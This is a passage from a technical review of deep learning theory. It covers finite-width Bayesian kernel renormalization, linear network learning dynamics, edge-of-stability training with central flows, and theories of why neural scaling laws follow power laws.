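where δ lists the training errors divided by T, and Q is the output kernel that the layers below would give without this feedback. The largest eigenvalues of Q grow in proportion to P, as does the sum of the squared errors. At a fixed temperature the scale therefore grows as P²/n times the mean squared training error. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 neurons, P²/n is 100, although 1/n is only 0.0001. An expansion in powers of 1/n treats both effects as equally small and fails when there are many examples. This confirms the suspicion that the depth-to-width ratio alone cannot tell whether the first-order correction of Roberts and Yaida is enough. Seroussi and colleagues keep all powers of the feature-learning scale and treat only 1/n itself as small.

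The theory was tested on plain networks with two hidden layers and 512 or 1,024 Gaussian inputs, labelled by a teacher network with one neuron in each hidden layer. The measured changes in the network agreed with the equations, and the hidden weights became more nearly Gaussian as the problem grew. But the plain networks learned features noticeably only when the output weights were scaled down, as in the rich regime of the previous section. Convolutional networks did not need this scaling.

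Kernel adaptation and rescaling describe the same posterior, and Helias and colleagues show how they connect. Rescaling is much easier to use because it needs only one number per layer. With 1,000 examples, kernel adaptation needs a matrix of a million entries for each layer. It was unclear whether one number per layer is enough for deep nonlinear networks.

### Several layers, and convolutional networks

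Li and Sompolinsky had already tried their equation on deep ReLU networks by simply inserting the ReLU kernel. This worked surprisingly well for one to five hidden layers but failed for deeper networks. It also failed near the point where a network has barely enough weights to fit its data, because the equation did not predict the peak in test error, typical of double descent, that appeared in simulations.

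In May 2026, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, gave a better justification for this approach. In a linear network, the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel follow a Wishart distribution, the distribution of a matrix built from products of Gaussian vectors. They assumed that the fluctuations in a nonlinear network have the same form once the remaining layers have transmitted them to the output. The output kernel of a plain network is then

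q₁q₂ … q_L × (infinite-width kernel)

Before training, each q is the average of the squares of n standard Gaussian numbers, like u above. The training data shift the most probable values of the q's, which at zero temperature and equal widths again satisfy the equation of Li and Sompolinsky. The infinite-width kernel still depends on the depth and the training inputs, but finite width only multiplies it by a single factor, even if the hidden layers change a lot.

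Baglioni and colleagues first checked the assumption on random networks. They measured the distribution of the product of the q's for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Gaussian inputs, including very rare values, and found it close to the prediction and far from a Gaussian. They then sampled the posterior of networks with 200 neurons per layer, using Langevin dynamics and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For an S-shaped activation function on MNIST, the theory accounted for 99.3% of the variation in training loss across depths and training set sizes, and 99.9% of the variation in test error.

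Overall, the theory worked for up to about ten layers and about a thousand examples, but it deviated systematically when depth and training set were both large. Beyond about five layers, the posterior can also be metastable, so a sampler can stay for a long time in one group of solutions even though others are more probable. Comparing the theory with a sampler's output is then difficult, because the sampler may not have reached the distribution the theory describes.

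The infinite-width kernel of a convolutional network combines similarities between small patches of two images. In the posterior of a finite network, different combinations of patches are rescaled by different factors, so the network can give more weight to the parts of an image that matter for the task. Riccardo Aiudi and colleagues described this local renormalization for networks with one hidden layer, and Baglioni and colleagues extended it to deep convolutional networks. Because the factors differ, they do not cancel in the average prediction, even at zero temperature.

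For plain networks, these results imply that the proportional regime cannot explain the steeper learning curves that Vyas and colleagues measured. If the average prediction is that of a fixed kernel, learning features cannot make sampled networks more accurate than the kernel's average prediction. Baglioni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the output scaling of the rich regime. In their theory, this scaling improves generalization mainly by reducing the variance between sampled networks and does little to improve the average prediction. Plain networks would need more data than the proportional regime provides to show a larger advantage.

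### When the data match the number of weights

A plain network whose width is comparable to the input dimension d has on the order of d² weights, so in the proportional regime it has far more weights than examples. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, studied the case in which the number of examples P grows as d² and is therefore comparable to the number of weights.

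A linear function of 150 inputs has 150 coefficients, the quadratic terms add 11,325, and the cubic terms add about 574,000. If the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, a kernel with no preferred directions must learn each coefficient separately. It learns little more than the linear part when the number of examples is proportional to d, the number of inputs, and it also learns the quadratic part with d² examples. A network can do better if the target is itself a network. A target, or teacher, network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons has only 11,325 weights, and a student network that finds them learns the terms of every degree at once.

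Barbier and colleagues considered a student with the same architecture as the teacher, whose prior is the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. Averaging the student's predictions over its posterior then gives the lowest mean squared error any method can reach with the same data. They calculated this error for networks with any fixed number of hidden layers and for many activation functions.

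The student improves through specialization transitions. With too little data, it does best by learning a general approximation of the target, and its hidden neurons do not match those of the teacher. Beyond a critical amount of data, individual neurons begin to line up with particular neurons of the teacher, and the student outperforms even a well-regularized kernel. Physicists had found such transitions in the 1990s in networks with only a few hidden neurons. Deep networks have one transition for each layer. The first layer specializes first and the deepest last, and within a layer some neurons specialize before others. For the same amount of data, the error is larger when the target has more layers.

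Tests of the theory used sampled networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached the predicted error when it started close to the teacher's weights. A model with fixed random features did worse, although it had about three times as many features as the network had weights.

In practice, training cannot start near the answer. In other experiments, training algorithms often got stuck at worse solutions, which the theory also predicts as local optima. Whether an algorithm can escape in a reasonable time depends on the target, particularly on whether the target's output weights are discrete. The optimal error is therefore the lowest the data allow, and a trained network's error may stay well above it. By contrast, at infinite width, gradient descent on a fixed kernel has no bad local optima and always reaches its solution eventually.

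### Sampled networks and trained ones

These theories are still open to the objection that nobody trains networks by sampling a posterior. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the noise in Langevin dynamics is equally strong in every direction, while the noise in stochastic gradient descent is proportional to the training errors and acts only in certain directions. Once a network fits all its examples exactly, the noise in stochastic gradient descent disappears and the weights stop moving, whereas Langevin dynamics would go on exploring other exact fits.

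Zhang and colleagues therefore derive a statistical weight for functions from the training noise instead of from a posterior. But they too need noise that is equal in all directions to make the theory solvable. Training on a stream of fresh examples with very noisy labels would produce such noise, unlike ordinary training on a fixed dataset.

Baglioni and colleagues reply that the posterior at low temperature typically generalizes about as well as a trained network, and that it removes the need to choose a training algorithm and its settings. Li and Sompolinsky compared their theory with gradient descent that starts from random weights and stops early. The test error rose with width for a large initial variance and fell for a small one, as in the posterior, but the agreement was only qualitative. Helias and colleagues note that a stationary distribution cannot describe methods that depend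 on the course of training, such as curriculum learning, in which the order of the examples matters.

The defence is most convincing for wide, shallow networks, where the samplers converge and the predictions are accurate. It is weaker where the posterior is metastable or has specialization transitions, because the outcome then depends on initialization and training time, which the posterior average does not include.

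The objection that theorists often assume Gaussian data does not apply to the rescaling theories, which take the actual training set as given and use the data only through the kernel and the labels. Their tests on digits and photographs are therefore valid, though limited to two-class tasks with at most a few thousand images.

The objection does apply to Barbier and colleagues, whose calculation assumes independent Gaussian inputs and a random teacher. They argue that a random multilayer perceptron is a reasonable general target because multilayer perceptrons can approximate a wide range of functions. They also point out that the number of words and word fragments used to train large language models is roughly proportional to the number of weights, which is closer to the regime they study than to any infinite-width limit. They hope some of their findings carry over qualitatively. The amounts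 of data at which the transitions occur probably do not, because they depend on inputs varying equally in every direction. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and a kernel can use this without specializing.

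## The course of training: linear networks solved exactly, and the limit on curvature

The Bayesian posterior describes where the weights may end up, but not how they get there. Two theories describe the path. One solves deep linear networks exactly throughout training. The other predicts the average path of the weights in real networks trained with steps so large that the weights oscillate.

### One component of a linear network

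A linear network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but because training adjusts two matrices that are multiplied together, the equations for the weights are nonlinear. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance.

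With such inputs, the correlations between inputs and answers contain everything that a linear network can learn. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix of these correlations into components. Each component links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. Suppose that the initial weights line up with the components, so that each component has its own path through the hidden layer. Let a be the weight on the first half of one such path and b the weight on the second half. The network then reproduces this component with strength ab, and the component adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss. If we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, gradient descent with very small steps gives

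da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a rate proportional to the other, so if both are close to zero, neither can move much. The difference a² − b² never changes. If a and b start out equal they therefore stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of food. Starting from u₀, the solution is

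u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. The table shows how two components, with strengths 2 and 1, grow from a starting value of 0.001.

| Time | Component of strength 2 | Component of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
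| 3 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss hardly changes during the first unit of time, then falls by two-thirds during the next. The stronger component is half learned at time 1.90 and the weaker one at 3.45. The stronger component takes 1.1 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of full strength, and the weaker one takes 2.2.

Without a hidden layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u. Both components would be half learned at time 0.69, with no plateau. The order in which the components are learned therefore comes from the hidden layer, even though that layer adds nothing to what the network can compute.

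### What sharpens the order

Smaller initial weights separate the components further. If both components start at 0.000001, they are half learned at times 3.63 and 6.91. Each component's rise takes as long as before, so there is now a distinct period when the network has learned the first component and almost none of the second.

Depth has a similar effect. With L layers of weights, all starting equal, the equation becomes

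du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With three layers and a starting strength of 0.001, the two components are half learned at times 4.7 and 9.1. The gap between them is almost three times as long as with two layers. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that noise from small batches and weight decay also strengthen this order.

The order in which components are learned matters most when the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are components. The network then learns only as many components as it has hidden neurons, and these are the strongest ones. The loss has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck, but it does have saddle points, where the gradient is zero even though the loss still decreases in some directions. The plateaus occur near these points.

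The plateaus lengthen with depth, but Saxe and colleagues showed that the number of training steps levels off as depth grows, provided that the weights start out aligned with the components and the learning rate suits the depth. When they trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, choosing the fastest of 20 learning rates for each depth, the training time levelled off and the best rate was inversely proportional to depth. Training took longer as depth increased with ordinary Gaussian initial weights, but not with orthogonal weights, which Xiao, Bahri and colleagues later used in their 10,000-layer network.

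### How far nonlinear networks follow

The formula assumes aligned initial weights, which nobody uses in practice. To test how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues generated 32 objects with 1,000 features each from a branching tree, so that objects on nearby branches shared more features. They trained linear networks on these objects from small random weights, and the strengths of the components followed the formula closely. A tanh network with one hidden layer learned the same components in the same order, at roughly the predicted times.

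In such data, the strongest components correspond to the broadest divisions of the tree, so the network learns broad categories before narrow ones. Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model the same progression in children. The 2023 review *Neural networks* reports that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of this development.

Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement to depend on the task. A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear, so the formula should describe its early training and become unreliable once the weights have grown. The theory cannot explain how networks learn some tasks, such as predicting the product of two inputs that are each 1 or −1. Neither input correlates with the product, so every component has strength zero and a linear network learns nothing, although a network with two ReLUs and a bias can fit the task exactly. *Make Haste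 Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to ReLU networks by building a theory out of linear modules.

The order in which components are learned also depends on the scale of the initial weights. If a starts large and b near zero, the tangent kernel of this small network, a² + b², hardly changes. Training is then lazy and has no plateau, and its speed does not depend on how strongly a component is related to the answers. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, but a fixed kernel can also produce this order, so observing it is not enough to confirm the linear theory.

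### Curvature and the learning rate

So far the steps have been infinitely small. With a finite learning rate η, curvature limits how large the steps can be. Suppose that the loss is ½Sx², a parabola with curvature S. Its gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x → x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If S is above 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows without limit. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9 and x shrinks toward zero, while a curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1 and x is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps.

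The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that, contrary to expectation, training can succeed even when the sharpness does not stay below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples, so that no random noise could obscure the result.

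In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily to 200, a rise they call progressive sharpening. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training would have diverged at this point on a parabola, but here the sharpness stayed at about 200 and the loss kept falling over long periods, though it rose and fell from step to step. They named this regime the edge of stability.

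They found the same behaviour in eleven plain and convolutional networks, in a transformer trained on text and in deep linear networks. When they cut a network's learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, its sharpness rose again and stopped near 300. The parabola also predicts how the threshold changes with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, and the sharpness levelled off at the new value.

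Avoiding the edge of stability would make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image classifier, with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and about 16,600 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16.

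### How oscillation lowers curvature

The network with two weights shows how training can recover from instability. Let s = 1 and η = 0.25, so the threshold 2/η is 8, and start at a = 3 and b = 0.3. The output is then 0.9, close to the target of 1. Wherever ab = s, the sharpness is a² + b². Near this starting point it is about 9.1, which is above the threshold, so that solution is unstable. The loss climbs from 0.005 to 0.40 over 12 steps as the output swings above and below the target, then falls back below 0.005 by step 19. The weights settle at about a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, where the sharpness is 6.7, below the threshold.

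With infinitely small steps, a² − b² would stay constant, but a finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²(s − ab)². Each swing therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness, and the swings continue until the fit is stable.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens for a large class of loss functions. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let h be the gradient of the sharpness S, which points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Suppose that the weights are displaced by a distance x along the sharpest direction v. Expanding the loss to third order gives

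gradient at the displaced point ≈ g + xSv + ½x²h

The second term drives the oscillation. It changes sign with x at every step, so it mostly cancels over time. The third term contains x², so it always has the same sign, and it lowers the sharpness because gradient descent moves against the gradient. Analyses in optimization theory usually expand the loss only to second order, which leaves this term out.

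Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then each step changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −g·h is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of h. While x is small, y grows at a steady rate. Once y is positive, x oscillates with growing amplitude. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and after it drops below the threshold, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again. The equations are equivalent to a classic predator-prey model, with the oscillation as the predator and the excess sharpness as the prey.

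Averaged over the cycles, training proceeds as if it minimized the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that the actual training path stays close to this constrained path, under conditions they checked on standard networks. The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps raising the sharpness and that only one direction is unstable. In practice, several directions usually reach the threshold, and their oscillations affect one another, often chaotically.

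### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by calculating only the average path. Let σ² be the average of x² over a few oscillations. The second term in the gradient averages to zero, which leaves an equation for the smoothed weights θ, with time now counted in steps:

dθ/dt = −η(g + ½σ²h)

Under this equation the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½βσ²). Since experiments show that it stays at 2/η, this rate must be zero, and therefore

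σ² = 2α/β

The oscillation is just strong enough to cancel the sharpening. With this value of σ², the equation removes the part of each step that would raise the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the stable region. When there are several unstable directions, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no curvature may rise above 2/η, the oscillation must lie in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and no variance can be negative. The resulting equation is called a central flow. When the sharpness is below 2/η, it reduces to gradient descent with very small steps.

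The loss along the central flow never increases. The loss recorded in training is higher because the weights oscillate from one side of a valley to the other, and the predicted excess is the sum of the variances of these oscillations divided by the learning rate η. The flow also separates two effects of a higher learning rate, which speeds up training but also confines the weights to flatter regions.

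Cohen and colleagues tested the predictions on six architectures. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer learned to classify a subset of the CIFAR-10 images. An LSTM (a type of recurrent network), a transformer and Mamba (a state-space model) learned to sort short sequences. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow over long periods of training, but kept moving away from the path that very small steps would follow. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the network's outputs on individual examples. In the vision transformer, three directions were unstable at one stage, and the flow accurately predicted the variance along each of them, although the oscillations looked erratic. They show the agreement as curves and give no overall error figure.

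The prediction covers every weight in a working network and has no fitted constants, and few theories of deep learning have passed a test this detailed. But the flow takes the gradient and the curvatures from the network at every moment. It predicts the path across a given loss surface but does not derive that surface from the architecture and the data, so it cannot give the final test error in advance.

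The prediction is less accurate at high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. It is usually more accurate for squared error than for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The derivation also assumes a smooth loss, and the prediction became less accurate as Cohen and colleagues gradually replaced a smooth activation function with the ReLU. Computing the flow takes so much computation that they could test only small networks on small datasets.

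Their averaging argument was informal. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites a more systematic derivation based on perturbation theory. Other papers, including *Edge Flow* (2026), propose rival smooth models.

### Adaptive optimizers and small batches

Central flows also cover RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. A simplified version with one step size for all weights shows how such optimizers behave at the edge of stability. This version divides the learning rate by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Oscillations increase the gradient, which shrinks the steps. The step size therefore settles, on average, at 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness S, even though the optimizer never measures the curvature.

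The learning rate then affects the step size only indirectly, by setting how strongly the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. A higher rate can slow training at first, but it later allows larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed the push towards flatter regions from the equations, training eventually became slower. The flow for RMSProp itself predicted trajectories well, though somewhat less accurately than the flow for gradient descent.

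The central-flow theory does not yet cover momentum or the small batches of stochastic gradient descent. In the 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value when the batches are small. It is lower for smaller batches and higher learning rates, but no formula predicts it from these settings. Huang and Deng explain that the noise in small batches, which is strongest along the sharpest directions, usually stabilizes training at a sharpness below 2/η. The central flow may be hard to extend to small batches, because the path then depends on the random choice of batches, and the weights may not oscillate around a single smooth curve. Other studies examine the edge of stability for Adam, and for momentum combined with small batches.

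### Why sharpness rises, and whether it matters

Both the self-stabilization argument and the central flow assume progressive sharpening. It is easy to derive in the network with two equal weights, where the sharpness starts at about s, falls to s/2 when the component is half learned, and then climbs to 2s. Simon and colleagues cite proofs of progressive sharpening in deep linear networks, but there is no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones.

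In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness rose less in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. The effect of width fits the theory of the tangent kernel. For squared error, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel approximately determines the sharpness, so a fixed kernel implies an almost fixed sharpness. Progressive sharpening therefore seems to require a kernel that changes during training. With cross-entropy, however, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training, when the network assigns high probability to its answers.

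The two-weight network does not explain why real networks usually finish training with a sharpness just under their threshold, because its own sharpness ended at 6.7, well below its threshold of 8. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function for which gradient descent does end with a sharpness close to 2/η, and proved why. The proof applies to that function and not to neural networks in general.

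Many researchers have hoped that low sharpness would explain generalization. They argue that in a flat region, small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, so the network does not depend on their exact values. Huang and Deng point to theoretical bounds that improve with flatness and to training methods designed to find flat regions.

But sharpness depends partly on how the weights represent a function. In the linear example, a = 3 and b = 1/3 give the same output as a = b = 1 for every input, and therefore the same test error, yet the sharpness is 9.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalizes, although it could still be a useful guide among the solutions that training reaches. Some definitions of flatness measure the volume of good solutions around a point,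 which is meant to avoid this problem.

Neither of the two experimental studies claims that lower sharpness improves generalization. Cohen and colleagues left the question out of their work on central flows because the best generalization usually requires small batches as well as a high learning rate, and their theory covers only the learning rate.

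## Why loss falls as a power law

Central flows cannot forecast a network's test loss, but for large models engineers often do so with a simple formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained hundreds of language models, in what became known as the Chinchilla experiments, varying the number of weights N and the amount of text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the results and obtained

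loss = 1.817 + 477.8/N^0.3473 + 2144/P^0.3672

P is the number of training tokens (words or word fragments). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The constant 1.817 estimates the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited weights and text.

For a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.53, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the right token. Ten times as many weights would lower the loss to 2.33, and so would ten times as many tokens. Both together would lower the loss to 2.13 and raise the typical probability to 12%.

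Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. The exponents determine how quickly loss falls with scale. With an exponent of 0.367, halving the data term takes 6.6 times as much text. The fit has five adjustable constants, so it's weak evidence for any theory. Predicting an exponent before training is a much harder test, because nothing can be adjusted afterwards and a small error in the exponent leads to a larger error in the predicted loss as scale increases. Over a millionfold increase in data, exponents of 0.30 and 0.37 give terms that differ by a factor of 2.6. Simon and colleagues and the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) both list the origin of the exponents as an open question.

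### Averages and the dimension of the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a power law, one of which is averaging. If the training set is fixed and the network's width n grows, its predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, with random deviations of about 1/√n. Deviations in opposite directions cancel to first order, so the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to their square, or 1/n. For a fixed small network and a growing training set of size P, the same argument gives an excess loss proportional to 1/P, so the exponent is 1 in both cases, whatever the data.

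Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for several architectures and datasets. They tested very wide networks trained on about 100 examples, and networks of about 1,000 weights trained on much larger datasets. In both cases, they increased the quantity that was already plentiful, whereas large models are usually trained where more weights or more data would still lower the loss a lot.

The other reason is resolution. Suppose that the network is large enough to fit any training set and that the inputs vary in d independent ways. Photographs have thousands of pixels, but d can be much smaller. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest of P training examples is proportional to P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. Between examples the network has to interpolate. For a smooth target, the error of a straight-line interpolation is proportional to the square of the distance,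 and the squared error to its fourth power:

loss ∝ P^(−4/d)

The exponent is 1 for d = 4, 1/3 for d = 12 and 0.1 for d = 40. If data are unlimited and each weight lets the network fit one more small region, the same argument implies that loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of weights.

In teacher-student experiments, where the researchers could choose d, the exponents followed 4/d closely, but the match was less clear for standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to images changed it a lot. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) used the formula in reverse, inferring from a fitted exponent of 0.54 that its data have at least 7.4 dimensions. That would test the theory only if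 someone also measured the dimension independently.

### Spectra and skills

In linear models, the exponent comes from the data's spectrum, because a kernel learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. Suppose that the i-th component has eigenvalue i^(−(1+a)) and contributes that same amount to the target. With P examples, the model learns roughly the first P components, and its loss is the sum of the rest, about P^(−a)/a. For a = 0.5, the loss is 0.2 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 10,000. A model with N features and unlimited data misses the components after the N-th, so its loss falls as N^(−a). Bahri and colleagues showed that smooth kernels on d-dimensional data typically have such spectra, with a proportional to 1/d, which connects this explanation with the previous one.

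Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved a model of this kind in 2022 with both N and P finite. In 2024, Zhengkang Zhang used Feynman diagrams to extend the solution to any amount of regularization and to explain why N and P play symmetrical roles. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that the exponent for whichever of N and P is the bottleneck depends on the data, while the exponent for the other is 1.

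Blake Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Cengiz Pehlevan added training time to such models, and then feature learning. For targets that are hard for the initial kernel, feature learning nearly doubled the exponent for training time. If every step uses fresh examples, training time also measures the amount of data, so this result may help explain why Vyas and colleagues found steeper learning curves for networks than for their tangent kernels.

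Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the components with discrete skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose that the text calls on skill k with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After the network has learned K skills, the missing ones contribute a loss proportional to K^(−a). If K is proportional to N, the exponent for model size is a. The exponent for data is lower. A skill must occur a certain number of times before the network can learn it, so learning skill k takes about k^(1+a) tokens, and

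loss ∝ P^(−a/(1+a))

A model size exponent of 0.35 therefore implies a data exponent of 0.26, lower than the 0.37 in the refitted formula. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers an alternative in which the network learns skills one after another and spends equal time on each. Both exponents then equal a, which is closer to the fit.

The model explains how individual abilities can appear suddenly even though the average loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues also grouped a language model's predictions into skills by comparing gradients, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies match the observed exponent. But as *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) points out, the power law in the frequencies is one of the model's hypotheses. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the model usually treats skills as independent, although complex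 skills build on simpler ones.

### Crowded representations

In the skills account, a network that lacks room for a skill leaves it out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) suggests that language models instead store far more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/n. When one feature is active, the readings for the others are therefore slightly wrong, with squared errors of about 1/n, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the model's width, n.

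They tested this on a small network that compresses thousands of features into n numbers and then reconstructs them. Weight decay controlled how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong overlap, the loss fell as about 1/n whether the frequencies declined linearly, exponentially or as a moderate power law. Only very unequal frequencies gave a larger exponent.

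In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the squared overlaps between the tokens' output vectors fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as n^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Depth grows with width in these families, so the fit does not isolate width's effect. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the overlaps were measured in the output layer and do not show what limits the rest of the network.

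### Predicting an exponent from statistics of text

Unlike the accounts above, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted a language model's data exponent from measurements of its training text. They assume that more text helps mainly because it lets a model use context from further back.

Their theory needs two measurements. One is the conditional entropy H_k, the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who knows the k tokens before it and the true statistics of the language. It falls as k grows:

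H_k − H_∞ ∝ k^(−γ)

The other is the correlation between tokens k positions apart. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how much more or less often the pair occurs at that distance than it would by chance. They arranged these numbers in a matrix and took its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the main pattern in them. This value falls as k^(−β).

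With P tokens of text, random noise in the estimated correlations is about 1/√P. A correlation at distance k stands out only if k^(−β) is larger than the noise, so the longest usable context is

k* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes nearly perfect use of the context up to k* and no use of anything earlier, its loss is the conditional entropy at k*. Substituting k* into the entropy formula gives

loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

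With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and reduces the excess loss by 35%.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on subsets of each dataset, with new training settings for each subset size. The table compares the predicted exponents with those of the learning curves.

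| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Observed, first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The predictions fit, and they correctly give WikiText the smaller exponent. The observed exponent for TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger training sets, and with 12 data points it barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a deviation once k* approaches the longest context a model can process.

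The theory also predicts how the loss for each context length k depends on the amount of text P. If we multiply that loss by k^γ and plot it against P/k^(2β), the curves for all k should coincide, and they nearly did. This is a more demanding test than matching a single slope. The one exception was a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories. Its curves coincided best with β at about 0.65, which would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but its learning curve still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

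The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If the loss at short context lengths fell more slowly than P^(−γ/(2β)), that slower rate would determine the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and it fell faster, as required. They expect the assumption to fail for kernels and shallow networks, which learn long contexts inefficiently. Networks that learn fast enough should all have the same exponent, whatever their architecture.

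The entropy exponent γ is hard to estimate because almost every long sequence of tokens is unique, which rules out computing H_k by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the loss of models trained on the largest available training set as an upper bound on H_k. Several architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The researchers did not fit γ to the learning curves, so the result meets the first section's standard for a derivation. But they needed trained models to estimate γ, so the result is not a forecast made before any training. For WikiText, the estimate also uses only the three shortest contexts.

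Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to obtain both γ and the observed exponents, which treats the irreducible loss as zero. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved a fitted model size exponent for Pythia, a family of open language models. The exponents in the table therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The usable contexts were also only a few tens of tokens long, while the largest language models process more than 100,000 tokens at a time.

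Łukasz Dębowski had earlier proposed a more abstract connection in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025). He reasons from word frequencies to vocabulary growth, then to the entropy of long texts, and finally to a scaling law. He leaves the values of the exponents to future work.

### An exponent of one-third for any text

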